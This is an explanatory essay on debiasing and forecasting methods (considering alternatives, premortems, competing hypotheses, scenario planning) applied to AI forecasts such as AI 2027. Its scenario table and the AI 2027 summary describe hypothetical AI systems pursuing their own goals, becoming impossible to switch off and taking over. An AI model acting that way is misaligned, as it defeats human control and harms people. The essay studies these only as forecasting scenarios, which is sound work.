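Most of the early experiments had only two possible outcomes, so the alternative was always the opposite. When people who have explained both outcomes give a moderate judgment, they could have reached it in several ways. Hirt and Markman compared three accounts:

- **Averaging:** people settle halfway between the two outcomes they have explained.
- **Confusion:** people no longer know what to think and choose the middle of the scale.
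- **Simulation:** explaining a second outcome shows people that the matter is less predictable than they thought, and they go on to imagine further outcomes.

In the first study, students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. The information was balanced, so a student could find support for a positive relationship between a taste for risk and success in the job, a negative one or none. Some students explained one of these possibilities and others explained two. They then gave their own opinion of the relationship on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant no relationship.

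| What students explained | Mean judgment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 |
| Negative only | 5.87 |
| None only | 8.10 |
| Positive only | 10.12 |
| Negative, then none | 8.24 |
| Positive, then none | 8.38 |
| Positive, then negative | 8.69 |

Students who explained both a negative relationship and no relationship gave nearly the same judgments as those who explained both a positive relationship and no relationship. If students had been averaging, the first group's judgments would have been clearly lower. Students also did not choose answers near 7 or feel less sure of their answers, as they would have if they had been confused. When they justified their judgments, they were about as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had. These results fit the simulation account.

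In a second study, considering an alternative helped even when the same team won in both outcomes. Students who explained both a narrow and a convincing win by one football team made predictions about as balanced as those of students who had explained nothing, although they remembered facts more favourable to that team than the others did.

The alternative does have to be plausible. In the third study, 115 baseball followers estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division in 1993. The estimate was 46% among those who explained nothing and 69% among those who explained why the Expos might win. It fell to 45% when people also explained why the St. Louis Cardinals might win, and to 51% when the second team was the Chicago Cubs. It was still 64% when the second team was the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to do well. People who explained a plausible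 rival's win also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, although most of them had not explained a Phillies win. This is the most direct evidence that considering one alternative leads people to consider others.

The Phillies went on to win the division, but they were already leading it during the study, and one result is weak evidence of accuracy. A second explanation can undo the effect of the first without making anyone a good forecaster. Hirt and Markman counted the exercise as a success when it returned people to the judgment of those who had explained nothing, and that judgment may have been poor. The people who put the Expos' chance at 46% ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos on average. If they thought the Phillies were at least as likely to win, that left at most 8% for the other five teams combined.

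In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) expected that learning and explaining a study's result would make it seem less surprising and more likely to recur. They found little sign of this among 112 online workers and 166 students. They suggest that explaining an alternative result, which every participant had to do, may have removed the bias. We can't know from these experiments whether it did, because no group skipped the exercise.

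### Listing what one does not know

A person can weigh both sides fairly and still be too confident because important facts are missing. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues asked people to write down two unknown facts that would help them choose the right answer. Someone comparing several cars' engines, for instance, might write that they do not know whether one model is a saloon or an SUV. Other participants gave two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right. The first of the two experiments below compared separate groups on four-choice questions. In the second, people answered ten two-choice questions normally and then ten more using one of the exercises.

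| Exercise | Mean confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four-choice questions** | | | |
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| List unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| **Two-choice questions** | | | |
| Before considering the alternative | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 |
| While considering the alternative | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 |
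| Before listing unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 |
| While listing unknowns | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 |

Overconfidence here is mean confidence minus the percentage correct. Listing unknowns lowered confidence more than considering the alternative did, and it reliably reduced overconfidence in both experiments. Walters and colleagues conclude that listing unknowns is the more effective exercise, but in both experiments the difference in overconfidence between the two exercises could have been due to chance.

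In the first experiment, considering the alternative, unlike listing unknowns, raised the share of correct answers by 6.6 percentage points. People who look for evidence for an answer they rejected sometimes find that it is better than their own and switch. Listing unknowns gives them less reason to switch, because a missing fact could favour either answer. The gain in correct answers did not recur in the second experiment.

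An exercise that made everyone less confident would harm people who were well calibrated. Walters and colleagues therefore separated subjects on which people tended to be overconfident, such as the calories in food, from those on which they did not, such as the populations of US states. Listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on the subjects that tended to produce it and made little difference on the others. This suggests that the exercise lowers confidence mainly where it is too high, though the evidence that the effect differed between the two kinds of subject was borderline.

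People can list only the gaps in their knowledge that they recognise. Walters and colleagues give the example of judging whether a country has nuclear weapons. Someone who does not know that such weapons can require enriched uranium will not list the country's uranium supply as an unknown. In forecasts about AI, even experts may not know which facts they lack.

### When looking for alternatives backfires

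Asking people for more alternatives can backfire. *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives* (Hirt, Kardes and Markman, 2004) describes an experiment by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues on hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was more predictable than it was. Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas, then thought of ways it could have ended differently. Thinking of two was easy and reduced their hindsight bias, but those asked for ten struggled and became more biased. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely.

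Hirt and colleagues found a similar effect when people considered alternatives on an unrelated subject. Basketball followers first explained why the Portland Trail Blazers would win their division. Some then named either two or eight rivals who might beat the favourite to a football title or a best television comedy award. Some people have little need for structure, meaning they are comfortable without clear and simple answers. In this group, those who named two rivals gave Portland a lower chance than those who named eight. Among people with a strong need for structure, the number made no reliable difference. This kind of exercise may therefore be least useful to the people most inclined to settle on an answer early.

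Considering an implausible alternative can also backfire by making another outcome seem more likely. Explaining a win by the Los Angeles Clippers, a consistently bad team, made people more confident in Portland than explaining only a Portland win did. Similarly, someone who expects gradual change from AI may become more certain of it after considering the most far-fetched story of sudden takeover.

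Finding two good explanations can create a different problem by making people reluctant to act. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, gave students a case about possible theft by employees of a fast-food chain, with no list of answers to choose from. In both of the paper's experiments, students who wrote two explanations were less willing to act before learning more than those who wrote one.

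The effect on the students' curiosity was mixed. In the second experiment, which supplied a store plan, accounts and other documents, a more detailed second explanation led students to ask about a wider range of topics, but having two explanations separately narrowed the range by about as much. Litchfield and Fan suggest that people may take having several explanations as a sign that they already have plenty of data. In the first experiment, students who developed two good explanations at the same time wanted to ask fewer questions than those who wrote one, imagined that it was wrong and then wrote another. Neither experiment tested whether students would have diagnosed the theft correctly.

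### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence services use a more elaborate exercise, which Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who hold different views.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including evidence that one would expect to see but does not.
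3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix by rewording or adding hypotheses and removing evidence that fits them all equally well.
5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The leader is the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.
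6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that could be mistaken or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, as well as naming the leader.
8. State which future events would show that the ranking needs to change.

A simplified matrix for the question of whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of 2003 might look like this:

| Evidence | Active weapons programme | No weapons, nothing to hide | No weapons, but bluffing |
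|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Iraq does not cooperate fully with inspectors | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Inspectors search suspected sites and find no weapons | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The first row does not separate the hypotheses, so the analyst removes it. Of the remaining rows, one counts against an active programme, one against having nothing to hide and none against bluffing. The exercise is useful here because it makes the analyst write down the bluffing hypothesis. Walters and colleagues mention later reports that Saddam Hussein, fearing a coup or a rebellion more than an American invasion, encouraged Iran and his own generals to believe that he might have such weapons.

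Counting inconsistencies is a crude way to rank hypotheses, however, because it leaves out how likely each hypothesis was beforehand and how strongly each item counts against it. Suppose an analyst began with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in the order of the columns. Suppose also that the chance of poor cooperation is 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 under the three hypotheses, and the chance of empty searches is 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95. Searches could come up empty even with an active programme because a country can hide weapons. If the two kinds of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives new credences of about 0.65, 0.14 and 0.21, so an active programme is still much more likely than either alternative. The count happened to favour bluffing, the hypothesis closest to the truth, but it would have done so even if bluffing had been a thousand times less likely at the start.

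Controlled tests of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses have been disappointing. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers could calculate. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that the method reduced their bias towards a favoured hypothesis, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

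Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami had reported a similar result in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). Analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method. The researchers got much better results than either group by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1 and then averaging them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin again found that the method did not improve accuracy, while adjusting and combining people's answers did.

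Mandel worked on all three studies. They used artificial problems that supplied the hypotheses, so they did not test whether the first step leads analysts to think of a possibility they would otherwise have missed. That is how the method helps in the Iraq example. The studies do show that people should not rely on the matrix to produce probabilities.

### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein described a quicker exercise for teams in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a team carries out a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then reads them out in turn. The team then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Because everyone has to explain the failure, people can voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

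Klein cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who found that people give more reasons for an event when they imagine it has definitely happened. The study did not show that the extra reasons are good predictions.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic and compared the premortem with other ways of criticising the plan, such as listing pros and cons. Confidence in the plan fell most after the premortem. But explanation bias would make failure seem more likely to anyone who had just explained it, even if the plan was sound. The study did not check whether any plan worked.

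### More accurate, or only less confident?

Listing all the reasons for and against each option has raised the share of correct answers. Considering a rejected answer has too, but in only one of the two experiments by Walters and colleagues. The evidence is better that exercises can bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Writing down a reason against their answer did this for Koriat's volunteers, and listing unknowns did it in both of Walters's experiments.

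The evidence for the premortem shows only that it lowers people's confidence. Explaining a plausible second outcome removes the bias that comes from explaining the first, but Hirt and Markman did not test whether the resulting forecasts were accurate. Analysis of competing hypotheses did not improve accuracy in the tests that measured it.

All the gains came on factual questions that people answered within minutes. A forecaster who puts the chance of gradual change at 0.9 may be as overconfident as those volunteers, but one who puts it at 0.4 may not be, and might not benefit from lowering the estimate.

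None of these experiments tested whether people use the alternatives when they answer the next question. In the experiments with children's drawings, people used them much more often when they had to write down a probability for every child. A forecaster could combine the exercises by writing down the best reasons against the favourite hypothesis, then the most important missing facts, and then a credence for each hypothesis to keep in view when answering the next question. Walters and colleagues think considering both the unknowns and the alternative may work better than either alone, but they did not test the combination.

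## Does scenario planning keep the future open?

Scenario planners describe several different futures and ask how a plan would do in each. Governments and companies use the method for decisions with long-term consequences, and people who study AI have adopted it. It should keep planners from reasoning only from their favourite possibility, because they have to work through the others. Trials give it mixed support. Scenarios change what experts recommend, but they can make every outcome seem more likely than it is.

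### From nuclear war to the price of oil

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote out imagined sequences of events by which a nuclear war might begin and develop. Two nuclear powers had never fought each other, so he had no records to extrapolate from. French government agencies took up similar methods in the same decade, for policies whose effects would last a generation.

Royal Dutch Shell was the first company to report using scenarios, in the late 1960s. Pierre Wack, a planner there, presented managers with futures in which oil became scarce and expensive. He hoped to change their "assumptions about how the world works" more than to predict the price. When the price jumped in 1973, Shell coped well and other companies took notice. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used the method, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts'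 Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

The best-known argument for scenario planning is Shell's success, but that is only one company in one crisis. A later field study linked the method to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use it in the first place.

### Four futures for one law

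*Deep Future*, a post by a software developer building an AI tool for scenario planning, lists the usual stages. Planners start with a focal question that has a date and a scope. The legislator with the slow AI law might ask how the country should regulate advanced AI over the next ten years.

They then list the forces that could affect the answer, such as the supply of computing power, the speed at which organisations adopt AI, rivalry between the United States and China, and the reliability of methods for controlling AI systems. Important forces that are predictable belong in every scenario, while important but uncertain ones can serve as axes, the dimensions along which the scenarios differ. Combining two axes, here the pace of change and whether people keep control, gives four scenarios.

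| Scenario | Pace | Can people direct and stop the AI systems? | Outline of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Decades | Yes | Hospitals, courts and factories change one procedure at a time, and regulators see most problems before they spread |
| Creeping dependence | Decades | No | Institutions hand over one task after another until nobody can switch the systems off without stopping payments and power |
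| Supervised sprint | A few years | Yes | AI speeds up AI research, but companies can still halt a system that misbehaves |
| Runaway | A few years | No | AI speeds up AI research, and the systems pursue aims of their own before anyone can stop them |

Creeping dependence was not in the running example's list of hypotheses, which divided fast change by who was in control but had only one entry for gradual change. Crossing the axes makes the planners fill every box, including those they had not thought about. But they will still miss whatever the axes leave out. If they had crossed the pace of change with which country was ahead, they could have written four stories without asking whether anyone was in control.

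The planners next expand each outline into a narrative that explains how the world gets there, and choose signposts, which are early signs that one of the stories is unfolding. A good signpost is much more likely in one scenario than in another, so its likelihood ratio is far from 1. If AI does a rising share of AI research for several quarters running, that points towards one of the fast scenarios. If a bank finds that it cannot switch off an AI system for even a day, that points towards creeping dependence.

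Finally, they test strategies against each scenario. The verdicts below are illustrative.

| Strategy | Slow adoption | Creeping dependence | Supervised sprint | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law that takes five years | Works | Works if it requires an off switch | Comes too late | Comes too late |
| Emergency power to halt new systems | Seldom needed | Little help, as no single moment looks like an emergency | Works | Works only if used early |
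| Permanent inspectors at AI companies | Useful but costly | Useful if they also visit the customers | Useful | Useful only early on |

A legislator who expects slow adoption would choose only the law. The table shows how much that choice depends on the expectation, and it gives a reason to add an emergency power to the law. It doesn't show how much to spend on each, because that depends partly on how likely the scenarios are, and many planners decline to give probabilities.

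### Why a detailed story seems likely

A narrative needs detail to be useful, but each added detail can only lower its probability. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983. At a conference the year before, they had asked 115 professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, even though every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

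Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account, support theory, in 1994. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. In their model, each description *A* has a degree of support, *s*(*A*), which depends on the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* as against *B* is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

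People tend to give an event a higher total probability when its description is split into parts, because the parts remind them of cases that the general description does not. In one study, students estimated a 58% chance that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged the components separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

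The same thing could happen with AI. A forecaster who gives loss of control a credence of 0.15 might then be asked separately about stolen models, sabotaged safety research, careless competition and creeping dependence, and answer 0.06 for each. If the four routes don't overlap, these answers imply a credence of at least 0.24 in loss of control. This contradicts the first estimate, but either could be wrong. The forecaster may have overlooked some routes at first, or may now be giving each one too much credence because it has been named.

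By contrast, people give too little probability to possibilities that aren't named. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers left out several major causes, people moved only a small part of the missing probability to "all other problems". A set of four scenarios can therefore keep people considering all four while drawing their attention away from the catch-all hypothesis that something else will happen.

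### Experts who gave the future 158%

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described a test in which he asked political experts to imagine various ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards the experts judged every outcome more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

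The scenario exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually better forecasters. The exercise reduced accuracy most among foxes who specialised in the country concerned. Presumably they could see how each story might come true, while hedgehogs dismissed the stranger stories.

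Accuracy on two subjects is limited evidence. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take a break-up more seriously would have made their forecasts less accurate. If Quebec had left, the same exercise would have made them more accurate. The 158% is an error regardless of what happened.

Dividing each probability by the total repairs this only if the exercise has inflated every probability in the same proportion. For example, an expert might start at 0.80 for a united Canada and 0.20 for a break-up. After picturing several kinds of break-up, the expert might give them 0.78 in all and still give unity 0.80. The total would then be 1.58, and rescaling would put the chance of a break-up at 0.49, more than twice the original figure, though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

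The baseball followers in Hirt and Markman's experiment became less biased towards one team after explaining how a plausible rival might win. This result is compatible with Tetlock's, because a second scenario can reduce bias towards the first even as people assign more probability to both and less to outcomes that nobody has described. Forecasters who use scenarios should therefore write down their probabilities before reading the scenarios, and check afterwards that their revised probabilities add up to 100%.

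### Ports, highways and poker chips

Organisations usually want scenarios to help them choose a plan, so Phadnis and colleagues tested how scenarios affect recommendations. They ran day-long workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency in the United States. Each host was weighing real investments with a 30-year horizon. The participants included government planners and heads of freight companies, and they knew the host would use their views.

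At the first two workshops, the experts began by saying whether the host should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group. Each group read about its scenario, watched a video and discussed what the region would need. Its members used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments and to veto those they considered wasteful in that future. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and the other groups' votes. The experts answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end.

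Many of the experts changed their minds, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At the state department, 55% of judgments differed between the start and end of the process, but the number at each confidence level did not change reliably. At the port, 69% differed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. The state department's experts opposed investments in 94 of 343 judgments at the end, up from 69 at the start.

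Earlier experiments with students produced conflicting results on how scenarios affect confidence. MBA students widened the ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests lower confidence, but psychology students who used scenarios became more confident than a control group.

Experts who worked with a single scenario tended to change their judgments to fit it. At the port, when an investment was useful in the expert's assigned scenario, 63% of changed judgments became more favourable, compared with 47% overall. When the investment was wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The questions were about the next 30 years, not the assigned scenario, so a randomly assigned scenario influenced the experts' advice about the real future. Some of the shift may have come from the discussion, since the same experts voted on which investments were useful.

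Experts were least likely to change the judgments they were most confident in. At the state department, people changed 36% of the judgments they had initially held with the highest level of confidence after one scenario, and about 70% of the others. Reading scenarios may be least useful to people who have already settled on one future.

At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from the least flexible, building specific projects, to the most flexible, setting money aside for later decisions. After the experts had worked with several scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%.

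This is the best evidence that scenarios can keep options open, though the experts' confidence did not change, only their choice of plan. But the workshops had no control group, and a day of discussion with other specialists might have had the same effect without scenarios. The experts also weren't responsible for the decisions. Nobody has checked whether the flexible plans were better, which would be hard to do for investments with a 30-year horizon.

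### One story about AI

AI forecasters have used scenarios in two ways. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story in great detail. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. Its staff then find signs that the AIs are working towards goals of their own, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and the AIs take over and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other it slows down and people narrowly keep control.

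The authors wrote that claims about the future are often too vague to be useful. They expected that writing a complete story would reveal questions and connections they had missed, and would let people check years later who had been right. They invited others to dispute the story and offered prizes for the best alternatives. They wrote it one period at a time to the end, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

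Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gave further reasons in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said that a story feels more real than an abstract argument and that more people finish it. He and his coauthors also learned from writing the hopeful ending, because they tried to describe a long pause that gave researchers time to make AI safe and could not come up with international politics for it that seemed realistic. They included two endings partly because they feared that a single one would make them look too certain.

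Lifland also described a problem for anyone who builds a story from the likeliest event at each step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the likeliest course in any month is that it doesn't happen. Over two years, though, the chance that it happens at least once is

$$1 - 0.97^{24} \approx 0.52$$

A writer who always picks the most likely next step would leave out an event that is unlikely at each step but will probably occur at some point. Repeating this belief digitization 24 times makes the story too ordinary. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may still have included too few strange events. But each such event is improbable in itself, so including it gives critics something to attack. *AI 2027*'s authors give perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would have the particular goals the story describes.

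### How people read *AI 2027*

The story reached far more people than a technical forecast would have. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. But many readers took the year in the title as a confident prediction. According to Lifland's interview with AXRP, the story's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. The median is the date by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only the most likely year. The most likely year can still be improbable, like gradual change in the running example. For instance, 2027 could have a 20% chance, with the rest spread thinly over later decades.

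Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, subtitled the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Some newspaper articles still implied that the authors had been sure of 2027, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Several compared 2027, which had been the authors' most likely year, with a newer median, and so exaggerated how much the forecast had changed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027".

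The second ending could not prevent this misreading because it changes who ends up in control but keeps the same fast timetable. Lifland told AXRP that people focused on the exact year more than the authors had expected, and that the submitted alternative scenarios were disappointing.

The authors did change their minds, twice. Their medians for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, first moved later:

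| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

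The main cause was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

### A story as a yardstick

Detailed predictions can be scored. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70% to 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo uses such comparisons to forecast. He writes down a trajectory, later checks whether the world is roughly following it, and then shifts the remaining dates to match the observed pace. At 75% of the scenario's pace, coding would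 be automated in mid-2027.

The method gives clear feedback, which a forecaster who writes only "AI may advance quickly" cannot get. However, it measures how fast the world is moving along a path the authors chose. It can't measure how well the world fits a different path, because nobody has written one out in the same detail. The judgment that events are "roughly on track" is also open to the distortion that Russo and colleagues found in people who already had a favourite.

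Some events in the story did not happen on time. The story has China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which it had not done, and surveys did not show the predicted rise in public attention to AI. The authors record both as misses, which is easier with dated claims than with general impressions.

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. This time the group labelled its scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, so readers have less reason to mistake the date for a forecast.

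### Sets of contrasting AI scenarios

The other practice is to publish several futures side by side, which makes them hard to mistake for a single prediction. The British government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* has five, including one in which AI disappoints. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published four, in which AI progress to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, explained how it chose the scenarios in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. Its researchers began with 25 factors that could change important decisions and kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold or whether the United States and China escalate their rivalry. Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 (2⁹) combinations. The researchers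 threw out those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and chose the types that mattered most for policy.

This method covers more dimensions than a two-by-two grid, and it makes the writers consider combinations they would not otherwise have thought of. But the pruning depends on their judgment. They dropped futures in which the two countries race but AI has not automated AI research, because they thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority in that case. They also dropped futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they considered these less relevant to policymakers, though not unlikely.

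The Centre describes four such rules, and applied literally they leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Automated AI research appears in half of the original combinations and in 168 of the remaining 210, or 80%. This is not an error, because the Centre offers its scenarios as aids to decision and not as predictions. But a reader who sees that most of the scenarios involve automated research may conclude that it is likely, when the writers selected them for other reasons.

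A set of scenarios also lacks the main advantage of a single story, which is that events can show it to be wrong. If one scenario has AI stalling and another has it taking off, almost any outcome will resemble something in the set. Writers could avoid this problem by giving each broad possibility a probability and listing, for each story, a few events that should happen by given dates.

### A vote share reported as a probability

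Putting probabilities on scenarios raises its own problems. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked its expert panel to predict what percentage of its members would choose each scenario at that date as the best match for what had happened. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these predicted shares as the chances of the two scenarios.

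Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Consider two panel members. One thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress so obvious that everyone will vote for it, and a 77% chance that nobody will. The other is certain that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Both can answer 23%, but the second gives no chance at all to rapid progress winning the vote. The first might even answer 0%, since that is the single most likely share. In general, the expected share is

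$$E[\text{share}] = \sum_i P(\text{future}_i) \times \text{share of votes in future}_i$$

This equals the probability that a scenario is the best match only if the panel would be unanimous in every possible future and people report the average share they expect rather than the most likely share.

A co-author of the report defended the design, arguing that nobody can settle objectively which of three long descriptions fits the world best, and that asking about the panel's later verdict gives forecasters something definite to predict and lets the institute reward accuracy. The institute still changed the report's wording in December 2025, and it now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

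The critics also complained that people who expected much less progress than the slow scenario had no option of their own. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some experts thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. METR's estimate makes a standstill look much less likely than it did in 2025, but people who expected one still had to choose the same answer as people who expected steady gains. Finding out whether the choice of scenarios also shifted the answers would require a second version of the question with a lower starting point.

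### Scenarios drafted by AI

A full scenario exercise takes a team days or months. The Centre for Future Generations worked on its set from August 2024 to April 2025. AI tools could make the work much faster. *Deep Future* describes an AI agent that helps to frame a question, searches for driving forces, drafts scenarios and suggests signposts and strategies. In 15 minutes, the agent produces what its developer considers several days' work, though not yet as well as an experienced facilitator would. It could also keep monitoring the news for signposts, a task human teams tend to neglect after delivering a report.

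The post describes early prototypes and reports no trial of whether people who use the agent forecast or plan any better. Tetlock's experts considered many scenarios, and each plausible one pushed the total of their probabilities further above 100%. A tool that quickly writes a dozen plausible scenarios could make that worse, unless it also collects the user's probabilities before and after and flags when they no longer add up to 100%.

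## How should priors and new evidence be weighed across several hypotheses?

A planner who assigns no probabilities to a set of scenarios cannot work out how much new evidence should change a plan, because Bayes' rule needs starting odds, or a prior. Transformative AI has no close precedents, so forecasters borrow a prior from a loosely similar group of cases, extend a trend, or divide the probability equally among the options. Each method involves a choice that can affect the answer as much as the evidence does.

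### Where a prior can come from

A reference class is a group of past cases that resemble the one in question, and the share that turned out a certain way serves as the prior. Forecasters often disagree about which class to use. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, describes his reasoning in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in the 25 years since the prize began, which suggests roughly a 20% chance of another solution in any five years. But the problems are about a century old on average, and one solution in a hundred years suggests only a 5% chance.

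Neither figure takes account of AI. Mayland also considered AI's results on mathematics tests but did not know how relevant they were. He gave the most weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from a solution. Mayland settled on 40% by 2030, about twice the panel's median. The median expert gave 60% for 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

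Trend extrapolation needs a quantity that has been growing steadily and a level at which the event should happen. The AI Futures Project has used METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that AI could replace a company's programmers once it could complete 80% of tasks that take a year, rather than 80% of tasks that take three years. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and a year of work is 2,000 hours, AI would reach the milestone in 66 months under his old assumptions and 42 months under his new ones.

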